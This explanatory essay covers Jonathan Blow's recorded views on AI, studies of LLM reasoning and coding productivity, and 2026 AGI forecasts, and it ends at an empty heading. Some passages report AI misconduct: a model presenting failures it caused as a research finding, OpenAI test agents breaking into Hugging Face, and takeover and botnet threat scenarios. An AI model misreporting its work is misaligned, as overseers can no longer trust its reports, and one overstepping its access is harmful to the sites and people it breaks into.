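# Jonathan Blow's skepticism about AI capability claims and artificial general intelligence

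## Who is Jonathan Blow, and what has Blow said about AI?

Jonathan Blow is an American game designer and programmer, known for the puzzle games *Braid* (2008), *The Witness* (2016) and *Order of the Sinking Star* (2026). Blow also designed Jai, a programming language intended as an alternative to C++ for making games. Blow has a reputation for bluntly judging other people's software, and programmers argue online about Blow's opinion of AI. But few dated statements about AI can be traced to Blow, and most of what circulates is in other people's words.

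*《沉星之序》制作人乔纳森·布洛访谈*, by the Chinese games journalist 泥头车 (2026), credits Blow's *Braid*, a game built around rewinding time, with showing the world what independent games could be. Blow's next game, *The Witness*, has more than 600 puzzles, which the player solves by drawing lines. The third, *Order of the Sinking Star*, took over ten years. *How Thekla created Order of the Sinking Star with 1,500 puzzles* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that Blow's studio, Thekla, released it on 8 October 2026 with as many as 1,500 puzzles, made by a team of about ten. Blow calls it a "game design supercollider" because it combines the rules of several existing puzzle games, used with their makers' permission. A couple of years before release, Thekla was in danger of running out of money, and it took on a publisher, Arc Games.

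### Jai, the engine and the complaint about software

Blow began the programming language Jai in 2014. The encyclopedia entry *Jai (programming language)* lists performance and simplicity among its aims, and describes its compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, as still in closed beta in February 2026. PCGamesN reported in *Ten years in the making, Jonathan Blow's new game* that *Order of the Sinking Star* started as a small engine test for the language. An engine is the software that draws a game's world and runs its rules. Thekla wrote its own, although most small studios license one, usually Unity or Unreal.

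Blow's reasons for this are partly practical. In an interview at the ChinaJoy trade fair in Shanghai, which Marvin (2026) published as *对谈Jonathan Blow与Arc Games负责人*, Blow pointed to the game's map, where the camera pulls back from a character walking on the ground to a view of the whole world without a break or stutter. Blow said a general-purpose engine would struggle with this because it carries many features the game never uses. Blow compared such engines to heavy trucks and Thekla's to a light sports car, but granted that Thekla's would be a poor choice for a game with huge amounts of detailed art. Blow also cited speed of work, telling 泥头车 that Thekla made its own language because greater efficiency usually means lower cost, but admitting that making the language takes a long time.

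Blow does not oppose all labor-saving tools. When Marvin asked what young developers should do, Blow recommended Unity or Unreal to anyone who wants to test an idea quickly. He said low-level work is worth the time for people who plan to stay with one kind of game for years and find that existing engines keep getting in the way. He called neither route better. He also said he never agonized over whether developing Jai was worth it, and that he reviews his progress every few months and adjusts course.

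An older and broader complaint, that the quality of software is declining, lies behind the practical reasons. Blow made the case in a 2019 talk, "Preventing the Collapse of Civilization". In a question to Blow, Marvin summed up the talk as a deep worry that programmers are losing the knowledge of how engines work underneath, and suggested that this worry was one of the motives for Jai. Blow replied about the map and the camera and did not address the suggested motive. No dated statement has turned up in which Blow extends the talk's argument to AI by saying that if people stop writing code themselves, fewer of them will understand it and the knowledge will be lost faster. Blow may believe that, but the argument should not be attributed to Blow without such a statement.

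Blow has high standards for finished work, which are relevant to interpreting Blow's remarks about what a tool can do. Thekla designed more than 3,000 puzzles for its new game, *Order of the Sinking Star*, and threw out about half. Blow told 泥头车 that each puzzle needs a central idea that fits in one sentence. When players find an easy way around that idea, the team repairs the level or drops it. Blow's choice of genre reflects a similar taste for simplicity. The game builds on Sokoban, the Japanese game of pushing boxes around a grid, and Blow told nicolith (2026), in *「異なるゲームをぶつけ、大爆発を起こす」*, that part of the appeal is that players can see where each object is and how it moves, with few hidden mechanisms. Somebody with these tastes will probably reject a lot of code that a typical employer would accept, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

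### The dated record on AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, is the best-known product built on one. A coding agent is an LLM that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person, though definitions vary a good deal. Capability claims are about what a system can do now, and a person can doubt them without having a view on forecasts of what later systems will do.

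The earliest statement dates from 22 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In a post addressed to the investor Marc Andreessen, Blow (2022) wrote that ChatGPT "spends 99.9% of its effort dodging questions" and gives "mealy-mouthed this-but-also-that answers". Blow also called it "afraid to have an opinion on anything" and "insufferable". Blow copied in Jason Rohrer "for reasons that will be obvious to some", presumably because Rohrer, another independent game designer, had earlier run a chatbot service on an older OpenAI model.

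Blow is complaining about evasiveness, not about ChatGPT's reasoning, understanding or code quality. Companies can largely control how evasive a model is. After an LLM has learned to predict text, its makers train it further on how to respond, including when to decline and when to give both sides. They can train a model to hedge or to sound confident whatever its ability, so the post is compatible with almost any opinion about how capable ChatGPT was. Blow also describes only his own experience "so far", gives no examples of the questions he asked, and plainly uses the figure of 99.9% to express exasperation rather than to report a count.

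The next evidence of Blow's view comes nearly three years later and is second-hand. In mid-October 2025, users of an online forum for programmers argued over a dismissal of LLM coding that they attributed to Blow. One commenter took the position to be that no LLM then available met Blow's standard, and found this unsurprising in someone who writes compilers and considers C++ and Rust inadequate. The commenter added that most working code would fail the same standard but earns money anyway. This objection bears on how much Blow's verdict would matter to other programmers, but the commenter was rebutting their own summary of Blow's position. The original statement has not surfaced, and its date, setting and wording are unknown. It is therefore unclear whether Blow was speaking of all programming or of the low-level kind that Thekla does, and whether the remark concerned chatbots, coding agents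 or both.

In March 2026 Blow responded publicly to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had thanked the people who once wrote complex software "character-by-character" and said it was already hard to remember how much effort that took. His premise was that writing code by hand belongs to the past. Blow's view of that premise would be useful here, but his full reply has not been found, so it is unclear what he said.

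### Computer-generated voices in Blow's own game

Thekla offered a free demo of *Order of the Sinking Star* from 15 to 22 June 2026 during Steam Next Fest, a promotional week on the PC games store Steam. The demo mixed lines recorded by professional actors with a voice that players could switch off. In the AI disclosure on Steam's *Order of the Sinking Star Demo* page, the developers called it a "placeholder computer-generated voice". They promised that the finished game would use only human voices, and added, "No AI generated content will be in the full release."

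Kotaku reported that players starting the demo first had to choose between leaving the generated voices on and picking an option labelled "No Clankers!" ("Clanker" is a joking insult for robots and AI.) The site's critic saw the menu as an attempt to have it both ways, with the studio including voices it knew would annoy people and then joking about the annoyance. With the voices off, the critic found only a handful of lines that appeared as subtitles alone. If that is right, human recordings already covered most of the script and the generated voices were placeholders for the rest. The critic concluded that Blow had made a point of emphasizing the generated voices. No explanation from Blow of the voices or the joke has turned up.

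The episode is weak evidence of what Blow thinks AI can do. Synthetic speech is a different technology from an LLM, and a studio can find it good enough for a temporary line without having any opinion on machine reasoning. The pledge about the full release concerns what goes into the product, and it comes from "the developers" collectively. The demo does show that Thekla under Blow did not refuse all computer-generated material at every stage.

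### October 2026: "not a fan"

The most recent evidence is from 13 October 2026, five days after the game's release. Introducing an interview with Blow, Takahashi wrote that Blow "does not embrace everything new" and is "not a fan of AI technology", even if it could make it easier to port the game's code to a new platform. This is Takahashi's paraphrase, but it is based on a conversation with Blow, so it is better evidence than a forum comment.

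Takahashi's half-sentence about porting leaves unclear whether Blow thinks AI could do the job. To port a game is to make it run on a machine it was not written for, such as a console. The makers of Unity and Unreal do much of this work for studios that license their engines. Thekla has its own language and engine and has to do the work alone, so automated help would save the team real labor. The "even if" can be read as Blow's own concession that AI could port a game. In that case, at least for this task, his dislike would come from taste, principle, or a worry about living with code that nobody on the team wrote, rather than from doubt about AI's capability. The phrase can equally be read as the journalist's aside, with Blow conceding nothing.

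LLMs learn to program from existing code, and little Jai code is public because the language is in closed beta. An LLM might well do worse on Jai than on C++ or Python. If Blow had a bad experience using one for Jai, that would be poor evidence of how well LLMs program in general. Blow is not on record as raising this issue.

### Reasoning, jobs, AGI and marketing

There is no known dated statement by Blow on whether LLMs reason or understand. The 2022 post is the closest, but its "afraid" is a figure of speech about cautious answers and doesn't imply a theory of machine minds. In the statements above, Blow does not argue that LLMs merely imitate their training text or that they cannot plan.

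The same goes for the replacement of programmers. The October 2025 dispute was about capability, specifically whether LLM code is good enough. Whether employers will hire fewer people is a forecast that depends on both the quality of the code and what employers will tolerate. Blow's decisions not to use AI in his own studio and to pay actors for the final voices are not predictions about other people's jobs.

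No record has come to light of Blow defining AGI, estimating when or how likely it is to arrive, or saying that it is far off or impossible. Blow may well have discussed it during long programming streams, where remarks are seldom transcribed. Unless a recording of such remarks surfaces, calling Blow a skeptic about AGI means extending a general dislike of AI to a question on which Blow has no traceable position.

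There is also no traceable statement by Blow on how AI companies market their products. Blow does have a history of criticizing commercial motives in games. Blow told 泥头车 that around 2008, designers at industry conferences were all discussing how to keep players hooked, and that many were annoyed when Blow called such games, including *World of Warcraft*, unethical. Blow also told Marvin that a publisher must understand how games are made and must not treat them as lottery tickets. Someone with these views might also distrust AI companies' marketing, but this is a guess about Blow's temperament and provides no testable argument.

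It is just as hard to tell whether Blow's view has changed. The two firmest pieces of evidence, "insufferable" in 2022 and "not a fan" in 2026, suggest steady dislike, but the first describes the manner of one early chatbot and the second a general attitude to the technology. AI also changed in between, from ChatGPT mostly answering questions in December 2022 to coding agents doing long programming tasks by October 2026. Blow does revise old verdicts in public, and told 泥头车 that *World of Warcraft* no longer looks so bad beside the games that came after it, but there is no comparable remark about AI, whether softer or harsher.

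## Can current AI reason and do a programmer's work?

People who argue about whether AI can reason use the word in three ways. Some mean that a system reliably solves new problems, including ones whose answers were not in its training text. Researchers can test this by setting problems and marking the answers. Others mean that internal steps cause the answer. An LLM might write out working that had no influence on its conclusion, so researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes, or examine the network itself. A third group means understanding as a person does, with some grasp of what the problem is about, and there is no agreed test for that.

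Blow has not said in any dated statement which of these abilities LLMs lack. Reliable problem-solving matters most to someone deciding whether to use a coding agent, and nearly all the evidence is about that ability.

### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025 a team at Apple published an experimental case for doubt. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The team suspected that models had already met many standard mathematics problems in training, so it used four puzzles that it could make larger without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping colored checkers along a line, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and restacking blocks.

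The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with the ordinary model V3, running each model 25 times at each puzzle size. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, its chains of thought became shorter, although it had plenty of room to write more.

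The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly the solution to such a puzzle grows. A player has three pegs and a stack of n discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This requires moving the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moving the largest disc to the third peg, and then moving the n − 1 discs on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Five discs need 31 moves, 10 discs need 1,023 and 15 discs need 32,767. The same method works for any number of discs, and a person can write it in a few lines, but listing every move for 15 discs at one a second would take more than nine hours.

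Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. With eight or more discs, which take at least 255 moves, the team found almost no correct solutions in its thinking. With 10 discs, it typically made about 100 correct moves before its first error. The team then put the solution method in the prompt, leaving the model only to carry it out, but its accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that reasoning models are poor at following logical steps. The result also fits a milder explanation, that the model already had the method, so supplying it made no difference, and the difficulty was in carrying it out over many moves.

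Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credits Claude Opus with writing most of it. Part of the reply concerns output limits. LLMs produce text in tokens (short words or pieces of words), and Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move. At that rate, a 15-disc answer would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Apple's team allowed. But an eight-disc answer takes only about 2,600, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short, citing one user's run in which a model described the pattern and wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain an incomplete answer but not a wrong move at step 100.

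Accumulated small errors don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that had the same chance of getting each move right and solved the five-disc puzzle 95% of the time should solve the eight-disc puzzle about 66% of the time, since 0.95 to the power of 255/31 is about 0.66. The team found almost no correct eight-disc solutions, so the error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. Apple's team had found a real weakness in early-2025 models at carrying out long procedures by hand.

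Lawsen's better point is that a model that fails to print every move may still have found the method. When Lawsen asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they succeeded at a very high rate, in under 5,000 tokens. A programmer would also write a program and let the computer produce the 32,767 moves. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models could have recalled from training. The result removes one reason to think the models lacked the method, but it is weak evidence that they could find a method for a new problem.

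Lawsen also found a mistake in the river puzzle. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but Apple's team had marked models as failing those cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, however, and that version can be solved in only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If so, these models relied heavily on familiarity, which is evidence against their ability to solve new problems reliably.

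The study contains less evidence on whether internal steps cause the answer. The team located correct and incorrect solutions within Claude's written thinking, and found that on easy puzzles the model often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. But the team did not change the steps to see whether the final answer would change. It cites other work on discrepancies between written thinking and final answers, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and others. Lawsen writes that models understand the solution, citing the working programs they wrote, but these are again evidence of problem-solving.

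### The mathematics of 2026

The models in that dispute are now well over a year old, and AI has since solved far harder problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's LLM, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n, extended to complex values of s. It is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. It implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

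The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from what came before. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein separately checked and confirmed both the proof and a later 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

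This is very strong evidence that AI can help solve new problems. Nobody had a proof of the hypothesis, so Claude could not have copied one from its training text. The Lean check also addresses the worry that fluent writing might hide a gap in the argument. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, but that takes much less work than reading the proof.

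Levent Alpöge had a substantial part in the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic had reported in August that Claude, when asked to resolve the hypothesis, failed but produced a new result along the way. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined that result and how it related to earlier work. Another employee, Eric Easley, produced a Lean version with Claude.

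Lean depends on years of human work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop at which mathematicians finished putting the prime number theorem, a result from 1896, into Lean. They added definitions and smaller proofs to Lean's library for later users to build on. So the Riemann proof is evidence of what Claude can do with a large library and an expert choosing the direction. It is much weaker evidence of what Claude would do for a user who cannot tell a promising approach from a hopeless one.

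OpenAI used more machine labor to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean. Here too, the human contribution is hard to separate from the machines'. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working on the same problem with Alpöge, building on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

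Famous successes don't show how often AI systems succeed, because nobody publishes a list of the problems on which the same systems failed. They also don't show what happens inside the model. A Lean proof is part of the model's output, so a researcher could check every line without learning which internal steps produced it.

### From proofs to programs

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct. Software tests can check that a program gives the right results in the cases somebody thought of, but they can't measure how hard the code will be to change in three years.

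A current model can also be strong at mathematics but weaker at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks down an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and software. It ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A programmer therefore can't infer much about coding agents from the Riemann proof.

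### Do the tools make programmers faster?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran that year. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

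The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Like Blow, these programmers were experienced and knew their own code well, so the trial is better evidence about programmers like him than about beginners or people starting a new project. It also shows that skilled programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. That is a reason for caution about enthusiasts who feel much faster, and equally about experts who reject the tools on impression alone.

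The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, chiefly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If the people and tasks that gain most from AI drop out, the results will understate AI's benefit. METR called it "likely" that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but said its data were only very weak evidence for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

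Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software firms shipped. One plausible reason is that people still have to review the code and can't read it as fast as an agent writes it. Because the result is about output, it doesn't show whether firms employ fewer programmers. A firm could use the same agents to cut staff or to attempt more projects.

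### How much still needs a person?

Google's figures show why the share of code that AI writes can be a misleading measure of how much of a programmer's work it does. In April 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, though engineers still had to approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

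The two figures are compatible because they count different things. If an agent writes 90 lines of every 100-line change and an engineer corrects the other 10, AI writes 90% of the code but completes none of the changes alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on one of its models, likewise found that some parts of AI research were becoming automatic while people stayed involved, and that the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. A programmer in such a company types much less but still has to decide what to build and whether the result is right.

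*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether models could do the work of Epoch AI's staff, which includes coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being tested.

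*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a second round of tests on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's own capability index, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

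The failure on every task is weaker evidence against AI than it seems, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator removes tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the ones that remain. Epoch's work is also mostly research rather than programming. Its results are better evidence that models still need supervision across a whole job than that they write bad code.

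### Whose code is the right test?

The main objection to Blow is that demanding low-level game code is a poor sample of all software. A game that draws 60 frames a second has under 17 milliseconds to prepare each one. An unnecessary five-millisecond delay uses almost a third of that time, but nobody would notice it on a company's expenses page. Most programmers also use languages with far more public code than Jai. A coding agent could fail at Thekla and still be very good at the work most programmers do. The forum commenter of October 2025 made roughly this objection.

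A defender of Blow could reply that bad code takes more work to change later, though Blow himself is not on record as making this argument. A program can pass all its tests while repeating the same logic in 20 places, and a programmer who needs to change that logic must find all 20. A team that keeps a program for a decade, as Thekla did with its engine, has to do this extra work repeatedly. The study of 700 firms fits this reply, since poor code could be one reason that more code did not lead to more software. But slow review or a shortage of good product ideas would have the same effect.

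The strength of the reply depends on how long the code will be used and who will change it. A script written to be used once won't need later changes. Agents may also be able to change messy code easily, which would make untidiness matter less than it did when people made every change by hand. Researchers could settle much of this by following similar programs for several years, some written mainly by agents and some by people, and comparing how much work each change takes. METR's trials can't settle it because they timed only individual tasks.

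Other well-known programmers hold different views. John Carmack, who wrote much of the engine code for *Doom* and *Quake*, has as much experience of low-level game programming as Blow. In an April 2025 post on X, he compared AI to earlier power tools for programmers and expected it to help the best developers go further and small teams do more, but he left open whether game jobs would grow or shrink. Carmack has a stake in the subject because he runs a company that is trying to build AGI, but his example makes it harder to attribute Blow's dislike to low-level work alone.

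David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, came to view AI coding tools more favorably. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he felt himself losing competence when he let AI write his code. In a January 2026 blog post, *Promoting AI agents*, he called supervised agents useful for fixing bugs and finishing whole features, but warned that anyone who expected them to replace professional programmers within minutes would be disappointed.

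## How do Blow's views compare with those of AI safety researchers and forecasters?

Skeptics about AI often conflate four claims: current models do not understand what they write, AGI is not near, AI companies exaggerate for money, and AI poses no grave danger. A person can accept any one of these without accepting the others.

Most definitions of AGI concern the work a system can do, so a system might qualify without understanding anything the way a person does. AI has already proved famous theorems, though people still disagree about whether it understands them. Even if AGI is far off, companies aren't necessarily exaggerating. A company might describe its current product accurately and make no forecast, or make a forecast that is honest but wrong. An oversold product can also still be dangerous, as when a drug company exaggerates the benefits of a medicine that has serious side effects.

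AI can also do harm without understanding anything. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei may be wrong about the scale, but the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on whether the agents understood what they were doing.

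People can also expect slow progress and still want safety work. In October 2025 an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI do what people intend) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that LLMs would never become AGI, and gave a median date for AGI somewhat after 2032. The researcher still defended preparing for AGI to arrive early, arguing that people routinely guard against threats that are far from certain.

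Blow is not known to have made any of the four claims in a dated statement. His 2022 complaint about evasive answers is closest to the first claim.

### How soon do forecasters expect AGI?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AGI is a lower bar, so their probability for it should be at least as high.

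Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives no percentage for the essay's headline forecast.

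Patel's main reason is how fast AI improved at mathematics. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at finding deep new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want changes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure both. A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is finding a measure AI cannot game. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that one good measure already exists, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel added that methods developed for one task often work on others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, for translation. Epoch found that models do worse on open-ended research than on clearly defined tasks. This is evidence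 against Patel, because someone still has to choose what to measure.

Some safety researchers are at least as worried about the near future. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

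Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power, each gain making the next one easier. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that it can. Both agree that society needs a plan. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, which would include Blow's *Order of the Sinking Star*.

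A far more skeptical post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025. Its author put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, but defined AGI more strictly than as the ability to do most intellectual work. It would have to think, plan and learn as people do, from no more examples than a person needs. The author argued that benchmarks reward memorization, that companies were running short of training text, and that LLMs had produced no novel discovery. The author's evidence included Apple's Tower of Hanoi result and the 19% slowdown METR measured.

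The point about discovery has held up poorly. The author told a commenter that an LLM would have a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs from it. The 2026 proofs largely meet that test, although experts guided some of them. The point about learning from few examples still stands, because a proof doesn't show how much training a system needed. But a probability below 0.1% leaves almost no room for one of the main arguments to be wrong. The alignment researcher who brought up the space heater also objected that LLMs had gone from a little-known idea to olympiad mathematics in about seven years, so a successor might advance as quickly.

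### How forecasters turn a trend into a date

Many of these forecasts draw on METR's measure of task length. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. This doesn't mean the model worked for five hours or could do everything a programmer does in an afternoon.

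If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, after t months it will be H₀ × 2^(t/d). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gave a doubling time of around 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was 3.6 months.

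A 2,000-hour working year is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from one to the other requires about 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at the recent pace but 39 months at the old one. The date therefore depends heavily on which pace a forecaster expects to continue.

The measurements are also uncertain for long time horizons, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would take on them. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that models still fall short of people when work requires judgment rather than a checkable answer. If much of a job requires such judgment, the horizon could keep doubling without AI being able to do the job.

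A forecaster must also decide how long a horizon would let a company dispense with its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what that horizon is, or whether any finite one would be enough, and calls this one of the method's "huge weaknesses". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo had earlier cut the required horizon, measured at 80% success, from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. This apparently mechanical method therefore relied partly on one forecaster's impression of a model.

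The group now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that AI could replace a company's programmers at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Exaggerating today's uplift would change that date less than getting the growth rate wrong. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range from METR's later experiment, adds only about a year, while doubling every ten months instead of five adds almost two years.

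AI forecasts warrant caution because they have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but by March this already seemed much too low.

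Then in November METR, after three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7-fold. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%. In August Lifland's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had been January 2030. By November the whole group expected AI to replace a company's researchers in 2027. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is sensible, but a change this large suggests that the new dates could move a long way too.

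### What an expert can learn from looking at the work

A skilled programmer can judge an AI model by giving it a task and reading the output, without relying on a trend line. This method catches faults that a pass-or-fail test misses. It also tests the model on the work the programmer cares about, which may be very different from METR's tasks.

The results of an expert's inspection are hard to generalize, though, because one expert sees a few tasks in one field, often with one tool, and may not record which model it was. Experts can also misjudge their own experience, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. One inspection also doesn't measure the rate of improvement, so a programmer could have been right to reject a model's code in 2025 without knowing how good the 2026 models' code would be.

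The two methods conflicted when Jim, a reader of Patel's essay who uses AI at work every day, wrote that its effect there was not what Patel described. Patel partly agreed, saying that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not do his video editor's job. But he expects AI to speed up AI research first, and the resulting models to become good at other work later. Jim's experience is good evidence about today's tools but rather weak evidence against that forecast. The forecast is also no reason for Jim to use a tool that doesn't help him now.

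An expert could get some of the benefits of both methods by giving each new model the same hard task and recording how much of the code needed rewriting. Over a few years, those notes would form a trend based on the expert's own standards.

### The argument from commercial incentives

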